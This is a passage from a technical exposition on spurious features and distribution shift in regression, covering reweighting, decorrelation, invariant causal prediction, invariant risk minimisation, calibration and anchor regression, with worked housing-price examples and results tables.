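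| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it | Accuracy after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but it rose by 26 points in one group and fell by 11 in another. In a related comparison, dropping hair colour while keeping the earrings feature lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings only. Dropping one spurious feature made the model rely more on the other, as in the example with the two bills.

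For toxic comment detection, the researchers replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a neutral token. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The share of toxic comments that the model recognised had differed by up to 70.1 points between terms, and this gap shrank to 28.4 points. For non-toxic comments, the largest gap shrank from 20.5 to 1.8 points. Accuracy rose by 19 points for non-toxic comments that contained "gay", but fell by 40 points for toxic ones. Some of the original labels were biased, such as a "toxic" label on "username is gay", so part of the measured drop in accuracy comes from faulty labels.

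The last column of the table shows self-training, a way to drop a feature without losing what it contributed. A model that uses s first predicts the targets of unlabelled cases, and a second model without s is then fitted to both the real labels and these predictions. In the linear theory, if there are more independent unlabelled cases than features, the second model gets exactly the coefficients Pθ + w(I − P)δ. It predicts as the first model did, but later changes in s don't affect it. It keeps the first model's errors in the uncovered directions. In the CelebA test, self-training recovered most of the overall accuracy lost by dropping the feature and kept most of the gain for people with earrings only.

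### When balancing works with unlimited data

Khani and Liang's counterexample needs a small sample. With unlimited data, whether balancing gives the spurious feature a coefficient of zero depends on how that feature is connected to the core ones. For two standardised features with c₂ = 0, the two-feature formula gives

β₂ = −ρc₁/(1 − ρ²),

which is zero only if the features are uncorrelated or the core feature does not predict the target either.

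Balancing works for the agent's commission. Suppose the analyst weights past sales so that price and commission become independent. This changes how often each combination of price and commission occurs, but not the distribution of floor area within each combination. Since the commission relates to floor area only through the price, it is now unrelated to both. The coefficients become 1 for floor area and 0 for the commission, the best values if the link breaks. If the link lasts, the error is 1 instead of 0.5, as calculated earlier.

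The same procedure harms a model with a redundant proxy. Let floor area x have variance 1, and let the price and the heating bill each equal x plus separate noise of variance 1. Ordinary least squares gives the bill a coefficient of zero. After balancing, the variance of x is 7/9, its covariance with both the price and the bill is 2/3, and the bill still has variance 2. The normal equations

(7/9)β₁ + (2/3)β₂ = 2/3
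(2/3)β₁ + 2β₂ = 0

give coefficients of 1.2 for floor area and −0.4 for the bill. Making high bills equally common among cheap and expensive homes creates a negative link between bill and price among homes of the same size. On the original population, the excess error rises from zero to 0.2, and it would be 0.36 if the bill became unrelated to floor area.

Balancing therefore suits features that are connected to the core features only through the target. This is often nearly the case in image classification. In a picture known to show a cow, for example, the shape of the animal's back is little help in predicting the background.

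### Refitting only the last layer

A neural network for regression usually ends in a linear layer, so the formula β = Σ⁻¹c applies to that layer, with the network's activations as features. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues proposed refitting only the last layer of a trained classifier on data without the spurious link.

This remedy addresses a changed relation. If the balanced data have the same distribution as the data in use, the refitted coefficients of a least-squares layer converge to β′. A linear refit can change the weight on the background, but it cannot recover information that the earlier layers discarded, so the activations must still contain the core feature.

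Balanced data are often scarce, so fitting to them can replace one source of error with another. With 100 normally distributed activations, 300 balanced examples and a correct linear model, the formula σ²p/(n − p − 1) gives an expected excess error of 0.50σ², compared with 0.05σ² for 2,000 examples. If there are fewer balanced examples than activations, the fit again depends on directions the data don't cover, and Khani and Liang's warning applies.

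### Continuous targets

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shortcut to Nowhere* that most methods for handling spurious correlations assume a small number of categories. An analyst can count and balance cows on grass and cows on sand, but a continuous target such as temperature or age has no natural groups to balance. *Shortcut to Nowhere* uses the term "deep spurious regression" for spurious correlations in neural networks with continuous targets.

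One experiment compared classification and regression on images of handwritten digits in which the background colour was spurious. One network classified the digit, and another predicted the angle of a rotated digit. For each colour, some digits or angles were common in training and others were rare. The classifier mostly either succeeded or failed on the unusual combinations, while the regression network's error grew smoothly as the angle moved further from the range that was common for that colour. Nearby target values therefore contain useful information about one another.

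A simple way to balance such data is to divide the target range into bins, count the examples for each combination of bin and attribute (such as colour), and weight each example by the inverse of the count for its combination. Examples from rare combinations then get very large weights. Xu and colleagues smooth the weights in two ways. Within each attribute, they estimate how common a target value is by also counting examples with nearby values. They also replace each count with an average over similar attributes. One version, L-MDS, judges similarity by comparing the attributes' target distributions, and another, F-MDS, compares their average activations.

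Yang AI Lab published results on four datasets, with test sets meant to cover the full range of combinations. The table gives the overall test errors.

| Target and spurious attribute | Ordinary training | Inverse-count weights | L-MDS | F-MDS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from faces; ethnicity | 7.39 | 8.42 | 7.30 | 7.22 | 7.23 |
| Temperature from sky images; camera | 3.68 | 4.25 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.49 |
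| Poverty from satellite images; country | 0.504 | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.492 |
| Running time of code; programming language | 268.7 | 253.7 | 243.4 | 250.5 | 248.2 |

Inverse-count weights did worse than ordinary training on three of the four datasets. For faces, they raised the error from 7.19 to 7.65 even for the combinations they were meant to help, those with few training examples. Taking the square root of the weights gave a lower overall error than ordinary training on three datasets.

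The new methods improved on ordinary training on all four datasets, but by only 2% to 4% on the three image datasets and 9% on code. Other methods nearly matched them on faces and beat them on sky images. Using both versions together gave a higher overall error on every dataset than using the better one alone. The gains also came with some increase in error on common combinations. On faces, F-MDS raised that error from 4.34 to 4.65.

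### Weighting the features towards independence

Balancing requires the analyst to know the spurious feature. Shen and colleagues instead propose weights that make all the features nearly independent of one another, without using the target at all. The aim is to limit the error from a nonlinear relation, since their bound on that error grows as the smallest eigenvalue of Σ shrinks. Their method, the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), has four steps:

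1. Build an artificial table by drawing each column's values at random from the same column of the real table. This keeps each feature's own distribution but breaks the links between features.
2. Train a classifier to tell artificial rows from real ones.
3. Give each real row a weight equal to the classifier's odds that the row is artificial, and divide by the average weight.
4. Fit the regression with these weights.

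If the real and artificial tables have the same number of rows, the true odds that a row came from the artificial table equal its density there divided by its density in the real table. Weighting each real row by this ratio makes the real table look like the artificial one.

For example, suppose two features each take the values 1 and −1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Among 1,000 homes, 950 have matching values and 50 do not. In the artificial table, each of the four combinations occurs about 250 times. Each matching home gets a weight of about 0.53 and each of the others gets 10, so 50 homes carry half of the total weight.

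This explains why SRDO needs a lot of data. If the relation is linear and the noise has constant variance, no weighting gives less noisy coefficients than ordinary least squares (the Gauss–Markov theorem). In this example, the coefficients are exactly as noisy in large samples as they are without weights. The problem is worse with normally distributed features, because the mean square of the ideal weights is infinite when two features have a correlation of 0.5 or more. Shen and colleagues' proof that suitable weights exist excludes this case because it requires the density ratio to be bounded.

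### What the weights can and cannot fix

When the target's mean depends only on the core features, reweighting the samples to make the features fully independent gives a spurious feature a coefficient of zero, for the reason explained earlier. Reweighting still has three limits.

The weights depend only on the features, so they leave the target's mean given the features unchanged. In the commission example with σ² = 1, that mean is (x₁ + x₂)/2, and every such weighting gives the coefficients ½ and ½. **Decorrelation cannot protect a model from a feature that is a consequence of the target.**

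Reweighting also requires training data that contains the unusual combinations of features. In the earlier example with two floor plans, floor area and number of rooms always differed by 0.14, so no weighting can create a large home with few rooms.

Decorrelation doesn't help when a single feature's range changes. With only one feature, the artificial table is a resampled copy of the real one, so the ideal weights all equal 1. The line fitted to y = x² on [0, 1] would still predict poorly on [1, 2].

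### Evidence for decorrelation weights

Shen and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed features in five correlated pairs and tested each model on data with various correlations. The table gives the average and, in brackets, the standard deviation of the root mean squared error across these test sets. The noise alone contributes an error of 1. The coefficient error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated coefficients and the stable coefficients θ.

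| Training correlation and sample size | Error, least squares | Error, SRDO | Coefficient error, least squares | Coefficient error, SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, n = 1,000 | 1.173 (0.047) | 1.141 (0.027) | 1.528 | 1.402 |
| 0.9, n = 1,000 | 1.476 (0.213) | 1.225 (0.065) | 2.964 | 2.544 |
| 0.9, n = 500 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) | 3.241 | 3.421 |
| 0.9, n = 10,000 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) | 3.168 | 2.762 |

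SRDO helped most with strong correlation and a large sample. With 500 observations, its coefficients were worse than those of least squares.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it appears because its "nonlinear" term is linear. Shen and colleagues set b(x) = vᵀx, where v is the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. This makes the training target exactly linear, with coefficients θ + v, and least squares converges to θ + v under any weights based on the features. Decorrelation therefore cannot move the coefficients closer to θ in a large sample, which leaves the gain at 10,000 observations unexplained.

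They also tested the method on house sales in King County, Washington State. They trained models with 16 features on homes built between 1900 and 1919 and tested them on six construction periods up to 2015. SRDO had the lowest average error, doing about as well as the other methods on the two oldest groups of homes and better on the four newer ones.

In *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) fit the sample weights and the regression together. Their method, Decorrelated Weighted Regression, minimises the weighted squared error while keeping the weighted covariances between features small and limiting the size of the weights. In their simulation, the target depends on core features and on a nonlinear term, the product of three of them, and biased sampling links one spurious feature to the target.

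With 2,000 observations and ten features, the weights reduced the total size of the spurious coefficients from 0.332 to 0.077. The average error across test sets fell from 0.514 to 0.473, and its spread fell from 0.090 to 0.012. Ridge regression and the lasso did slightly worse than least squares. With 40 features and a somewhat weaker spurious link, the weights reduced the spurious coefficients only from 0.661 to 0.606, but the average error still fell from 0.532 to 0.490.

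The weighted model did worse than the others when the test data had nearly the same spurious link as the training data. In that case, the spurious feature is a useful stand-in for the missing product term. Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on one American state and used them to predict air pollution from weather in ten. The weights raised the error in states with similar weather and lowered it in less similar ones. They used data from four states to choose the settings, so this was not quite a single-source test.

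Kuang and colleagues' proof that the spurious coefficients vanish requires independence, but their method mainly removes correlation. This difference mattered in the earlier example with x₂ = x₁² − 1. They suggest adding powers of the features to the covariance condition, and report that removing the correlations in their simulations also weakened the link between the spurious feature and the missing term.

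### Using unlabelled data from the new distribution

An analyst who already has feature values from the new population can adjust the model to that particular shift. Eyre and colleagues do this with SpAR (Spectral Adapted Regressor), which can also adjust the last layer of a neural network. They assume that the true relation is linear and does not change, so SpAR addresses only fitting error.

SpAR starts from the least-squares coefficients and finds the eigenvectors of the new features' covariance matrix. For each eigenvector e, with variance ℓ′ in the new data, it compares two expected errors:

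- keeping the fitted coefficient along e costs σ²ℓ′eᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹e, because of noise in the training targets,
- setting it to zero costs ℓ′(θᵀe)², because the model then ignores any real signal there.

SpAR removes a component of the coefficient vector when keeping it appears to add more error than removing it. Noise adds the most error along directions that have low variance in the training data but whose variance grows in the new data, a pattern Eyre and colleagues call spectral inflation.

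However, ℓ′ multiplies both the expected error from keeping a direction and the expected error from removing it, so it cancels when the two are compared. The new data determine which directions SpAR tests and how much each decision affects the error, but growth in variance alone does not decide whether a direction stays. Since θ is unknown, SpAR uses the fitted coefficients instead, with a threshold to allow for noise. At the setting that Eyre and colleagues use on real data, it removes a direction unless the fitted coefficient is at least 3.3 standard errors from zero. A direction whose true coefficient is two standard errors from zero would fail this strict test about 90% of the time, although removing it quadruples the expected error along that direction.

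In the earlier example, with 200 homes, noise of variance 1 and a correlation that reverses from 0.99 to −0.99, least squares has an expected excess error of about 1.0, nearly all of it along (1, −1). If the true coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5, there is no signal in that direction, so SpAR almost always removes the direction and, with it, nearly all of the error. If they are 1 and 0, removing the direction also adds an error of about 1.0, so SpAR does no better than least squares.

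Eyre and colleagues' simulations show the same contrast. They used two features, one of which barely varied in training but varied widely in the test data. SpAR reduced the total squared error from about 2.5 million to 2.8 when the target depended almost entirely on the other feature, but its error was still about 159,000 when the target depended almost entirely on the feature that had barely varied. Without a shift, SpAR did not change the least-squares fit and had an error of 1.7, while principal component regression, which always dropped the second principal component, had an error of 804.

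The gains on real networks were much smaller. On two image datasets, SpAR lowered the error of four training methods by about 0.5% to 4%, less than the typical variation between training runs. In one of these datasets, the link between colour and rotation angle is reversed between the training and test data, and SpAR reduced the error of an ordinarily trained network only from 0.155 to 0.154.

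## Finding coefficients that stay the same across several environments

If the relation between a feature and the target differs between two towns or two years, it may well differ again. Data from a single source rarely show which relations will change, so the methods below compare regressions across several environments and look for coefficients that agree.

### What a second environment reveals

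Take the earlier example in which price y is floor area x₁ plus noise, and the agent's commission x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. Let σ², the variance of both floor area and the noise in price, be 1 in one town and 4 in another. With unlimited data, least squares gives these results:

| Features in the model | Coefficients, σ² = 1 | Coefficients, σ² = 4 | Residual variance, σ² = 1 | Residual variance, σ² = 4 |
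|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 8 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| x₂ | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only the model that uses floor area alone has the same coefficient in every town. An analyst with data from one town would have no reason to prefer that model, since the model with both features fits better in each town.

If we pool the data, with half of the homes from each town, the covariances are the same as if σ² were 2.5 everywhere, and least squares gives coefficients of 0.29 and 0.71. Minimising the larger of the two towns' errors puts even more weight on the commission, giving 0.2 and 0.8, the best coefficients for the town with noisier prices. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, minimising the worst training error amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors. In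 this example, every such average gives the commission a coefficient between 0.5 and 0.8.

Each method needs a second requirement besides stable coefficients. A model with no features has no coefficients that could change, but it predicts poorly.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that for some set of features, the target is a linear function of those features plus noise, with the same coefficients in every environment. The noise must be independent of these features and have the same distribution across environments. The features can have any distribution in each environment. The direct causes of the target form such a set if the relation is linear, the environments do not interfere with the target itself, and no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

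Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the coefficients and the residual variance are the same in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the features that all of these subsets have in common.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95%, every reported feature belongs to the true set. This is because whenever the true set passes its test, it is one of the sets in step 3, so any feature common to all of those sets must belong to it.

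Step 3 matters when the environments differ too little. Suppose the two towns differ only in the variance of floor area, which is 1 in one town and 4 in the other, and all the noise terms have variance 1. A regression on floor area alone then has a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in both towns. The regression on both features is equally stable, with coefficients of 0.5 each and a residual variance of 0.5. Both sets of features pass, so the method returns floor area, the only feature they share.

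In the original example, the method fails because the noise in price also changes. The coefficient of x₁ is 1 in both towns, but the residual variance rises from 1 to 4, so the test rejects the set {x₁}. With enough data, it also rejects the other three sets in the table. Peters and colleagues point out that when no set passes, the method reports no features, so its result is uninformative but not false.

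A small sample can instead lead to a wrong answer. Peters and colleagues also offer a faster test, which fits one model to the pooled data and compares the means and variances of its residuals between environments. For the commission alone, these variances are 0.75 and 0.92, which are hard to tell apart with 100 homes from each town. For floor area alone, they are 1 and 4. The test will nearly always reject floor area and usually accept the commission, so the method will usually report the spurious feature. The 95% guarantee does not apply, because no set of features meets the assumption.

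When the assumption does hold, the guarantee appears to work well. Peters and colleagues simulated 100 settings, with 1,000 datasets each, and recorded how often each method named a false cause. Invariant causal prediction kept this error rate within its 5% limit, while the rates for the other methods reached 40% or more. It was less successful at finding the complete set of causes, doing best in 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that relies on non-normal noise.

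### Allowing the noise to change

Leaving the residual variance out of the test would not fix the method, because the empty set would then always pass and no feature would belong to every accepted set. An alternative is to look for the stable set that predicts best.

*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (2023) develops an estimator of this kind. It assumes only that the noise is uncorrelated with the core features in each environment, so the noise variance can change. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which a limited number of environments is enough to find the core features. Every set of features that contains a misleading one must have different coefficients in at least two environments. A feature is misleading if it helps predict the noise left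 after accounting for the core features.

The two towns in the table meet this condition because both models that include the commission have coefficients that differ between the towns. The towns that differ only in the variance of floor area do not meet it. When the condition holds, the estimator's error shrinks with the sample size at the best rate possible for ordinary linear regression.

Finding these coefficients is computationally difficult. Checking one subset of features takes little more than a regression in each environment, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same nonzero coefficients in two environments, even when the covariances are known exactly. A fast algorithm is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody has found a fast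 way to solve. The problem remains NP-hard when the condition on misleading features holds.

Even an approximate answer is hard to find. The lasso usually predicts well even when it selects the wrong features, but Gu and colleagues show that no fast algorithm for finding stable coefficients can guarantee a reasonable prediction error, unless all those other problems have fast solutions too. These results apply to the worst case, and particular datasets may be much easier. In a study of 6,170 yeast genes, Peters and colleagues made the search manageable by choosing ten candidate causes for each gene and testing sets of at most three. This works only if the ten candidates include the true causes.

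### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing among subsets makes sense when each feature is either core or spurious. A pixel in a photograph is neither, since it can show part of an animal in one picture and part of the background in another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for a representation Φ, which computes new features from the original ones. They require that a single predictor w on these new features be optimal in every environment. With Rₑ for the mean squared error in environment e, the method, invariant risk minimisation, is to

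minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising Rₑ(w∘Φ) in every e.

If both Φ and w are linear, the final prediction is vᵀx for some coefficients v on the original features. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that v satisfies the constraint for some Φ exactly when vᵀ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment. For squared error, this becomes

vᵀ(cₑ − Σₑv) = 0,

which means that the prediction is uncorrelated with its own residual in each environment. Put differently, regressing the target on a nonzero prediction gives a slope of 1 everywhere.

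This condition solves the example that defeated invariant causal prediction. With s = v₁ + v₂, the covariance between the prediction and its residual is

σ²[s(1 − s) + v₂(1 − v₂)] − v₂².

It can be zero at both σ² = 1 and σ² = 4 only if the bracket and v₂² are both zero. So v₂ = 0, and v₁ is either 0 or 1. The average error across the two towns is 5 if v₁ = 0, which predicts zero for every house, and 2.5 if v₁ = 1, which uses floor area with a coefficient of 1. Invariant risk minimisation therefore gives (1, 0) despite the change in noise.

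The two methods also disagree when the towns differ only in the variance of floor area. The coefficients (0.5, 0.5) then satisfy the constraint and have the lowest error, so invariant risk minimisation keeps the commission, while invariant causal prediction reports only floor area. The better answer depends on whether the commission's link to price will change later, and the data from these two towns provide no evidence about that.

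The constrained problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. For a linear model with squared error, this version, IRMv1, adds 4λ times the squared covariance between prediction and residual, summed over environments. In the original example with unlimited data, the commission's coefficient shrinks slowly as λ grows. At λ = 100, the coefficients are about 0.93 for floor area and 0.20 for the commission, and at λ = 10,000 the commission's coefficient is still about 0.05. This happens because v₁ can adjust to offset most of the violation, which leaves a penalty proportional to only the fourth power of v₂.

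For nonlinear models, the penalty can also fail to detect what it should. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical linear form can fail to find natural invariances in very simple problems based on the method's motivating examples. It can then predict worse in new environments than ordinary training on pooled data.

### How many environments are enough

Two towns were enough to rule out one spurious feature, but more spurious features generally require more environments. For d features and a representation of rank r, the linear guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues prove requires at least

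d − r + d/r

environments, which must also differ in sufficiently varied ways. They call this pessimistic. In their simulations with ten core and ten spurious features, the formula gives 12 for a representation of rank 10, but they used only three training environments. Invariant risk minimisation still recovered the coefficients more accurately than pooled training or invariant causal prediction in all eight versions of the simulation.

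*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classification problem in which the label determines the means of normally distributed features, and the means and variances of some features differ between environments. With unlimited data and a linear model, invariant risk minimisation recovers the best stable classifier if there are more environments than changing features. With fewer environments, or an equal number, its solution relies on the changing features, and a classifier that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the best stable one.

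For example, suppose floor area and all noise terms have variance 1, and the table of sales lists both the agent's commission and a transfer tax. In the first town, the commission is the price y plus noise, and the tax is 2y plus noise. In the second town, the commission is 2y plus noise, and the tax is y plus noise. Each feature's relation to price changes between towns, but their sum is 3y plus noise of variance 2 in both.

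In both towns, the best linear model based on floor area and the sum of the two payments has a coefficient of 0.18 on floor area and 0.27 on each payment. This model satisfies the constraint of invariant risk minimisation and has an error of 0.18. A model that uses floor area alone has an error of 1, so the method will not choose it. If both payments become unrelated to price in a third town but keep noise of variance 1, the error of the model that uses the payments rises to 1.82.

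A combination of spurious features looks stable only if it has the same link to the target in every environment, so each environment puts one condition on its weights. If there are no more environments than spurious features, some combination can usually meet all of these conditions. Methods that search subsets of features avoid this problem in the two-town example. Least squares gives different coefficients in the two towns once the model includes the commission or the tax, so floor area alone is the only subset with stable coefficients. These methods lose that advantage if the recorded features are mixtures of core and spurious quantities.

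Rosenfeld and colleagues expect image data to have far more changing features than environments. They also show that a model with a nonlinear representation can nearly optimise the penalised objective and look almost identical to the best stable classifier on the training data. But the model behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier in an environment that differs enough from those in training.

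### Calibration in every environment

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose calibration as a criterion that is easier to measure. A model is calibrated if the average outcome among all cases with the same prediction equals that prediction. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably uses a feature whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals.

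When the data are centred and normally distributed and the model is linear, the predicted mean is calibrated exactly when regressing the target on the prediction gives a slope of 1. This is the same as the linear condition of invariant risk minimisation, so (1, 0) passes in both towns of the original example. Wald and colleagues also require regression models to predict the right variance. A model with one fixed variance would fail this requirement, for the same reason that invariant causal prediction rejects floor area. Outside this simple case, calibration is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty because it applies separately at every predicted value. Wald and colleagues show that calibration identifies the right classifier in a classification problem where IRMv1 fails.

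Their guarantee for linear regression covers core features whose distribution changes and spurious features that are consequences of the target. The noise in the target must have the same variance in every environment. If there are more environments than spurious features, and also more than the number of core features plus two, then under mild conditions any linear model that is calibrated in all of them has the true core coefficients and puts no weight on the spurious features. So calibration, too, needs more environments as the number of spurious features grows. The model must also be required to be accurate, because always predicting the average is perfectly calibrated in a single environment.

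### Anchor regression

A model that works under every possible change may be too cautious if the actual changes are small. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, let the analyst choose how large a change to prepare for. They use a variable A, the anchor, which could record the town or year of each observation. Let r = y − bᵀx be the residual, and r_A the part of it that A linearly explains. If A is a set of town labels, r_A is the average residual in the home's town. Anchor regression minimises

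E[(r − r_A)²] + γE[r_A²],

where γ is a weight that the analyst sets:

- At γ = 0, only differences within towns count. The result is the same as subtracting each town's averages from all the data before fitting.
- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is least squares.
- As γ → ∞, the fit makes the average residual in every town as close to zero as possible. Economists call this estimator two-stage least squares, or instrumental variables regression.

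To compute the coefficients, the analyst takes the part of every variable that A explains, multiplies it by √γ, leaves the rest unchanged and runs least squares.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the method with one feature x and a hidden variable h:

x = A + h + noise
y = x + 2h + noise.

A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and h and both noise terms have variance 1. In a housing example, A could be a difference between two towns that affects floor area, and h could be neighbourhood wealth. The causal coefficient of x is 1, but the hidden variable raises the least-squares coefficient to 1.67.

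Suppose the model is used in a new town where A has the value t. For a coefficient b = 1 + u, the mean squared error is

u²(t² + 2) − 4u + 5.

Anchor regression minimises the same expression with γ in place of t², which is the error under a shift of size √γ. Because the error grows with t², this is also the worst error over all shifts up to that size. The minimum is at b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ).

| Weight γ | Coefficient b | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
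|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.0 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.29 | 6.1 |
| → ∞ | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error under every shift, but anchor regression with γ = 5 has lower error until the shift exceeds about 3.5, and even least squares has lower error for shifts smaller than 2. The shifts in training have size 1.

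In the general theorem, which covers linear systems, the objective likewise equals the worst mean squared error over all shifts in the same directions as those A caused in training and up to √γ times as strong. The theorem still holds if A affects the target or the hidden variable directly, although the limit γ → ∞ then no longer gives the causal coefficient. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues where the shift acts on the hidden variable, the causal coefficient has a larger error than anchor regression with γ = 0, 1 or 5, whatever the size of the shift. So knowing a feature's causal effect is not always enough to predict well after a shift.

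The guarantee does not cover changes in how one variable depends on another. Anchor regression detects differences in averages between environments, but the two towns in the commission example differ only in their variances and covariances. All averages are zero in both towns, so r_A is zero for every model, and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares coefficients, 0.29 and 0.71, for every γ.

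Ridge regression has a comparable guarantee for another kind of bounded change. If the features pick up independent measurement errors when the model is used, each with a variance of at most λ, the worst-case error is the training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that this is the quantity ridge regression minimises.

### Keeping part of an unstable feature

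Anchor regression cannot reduce the weight on the commission gradually, while methods that look for stable coefficients aim to remove it completely. Removing it makes predictions worse whenever the feature would still have helped. Gu and colleagues describe two training environments for classifying cows and camels, in which 95% and 70% of the animals appear on their usual background. Because this share changes, a stable model ignores the background. This is right if every new animal appears on the wrong background, but it gives up useful information if more than half appear on the usual one.

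One compromise minimises the pooled squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient. The penalty is larger for features that make the fitted predictions vary more between environments when included. The result is pooled least squares with no penalty and, under suitable conditions, the fully stable model with a large enough penalty. Between these extremes, the estimator minimises the worst-case error over a bounded set of distributions that allows more change in the spurious directions than in the stable ones.

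In the two towns with σ² = 1 and σ² = 4, suppose we penalize only the commission's coefficient, because floor area's coefficient is stable when it is the only feature. As the penalty grows, the commission's coefficient falls steadily from 0.71 to 0, and floor area's rises from 0.29 to 1. When the commission's coefficient is half its original value, the average training error is 1.16, compared with 0.71 for pooled least squares and 2.5 for floor area alone. This model keeps three quarters of the reduction in error from using the commission, as in the earlier calculation with a reduced coefficient.

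The compromise also limits the computation, because the analyst sets the penalties by examining only sets of features up to a chosen size. Small sets are enough if the features are related in a suitably simple way, but the analyst cannot know this in advance. Examining sets of every size removes the need for this condition but makes the search exponential again.
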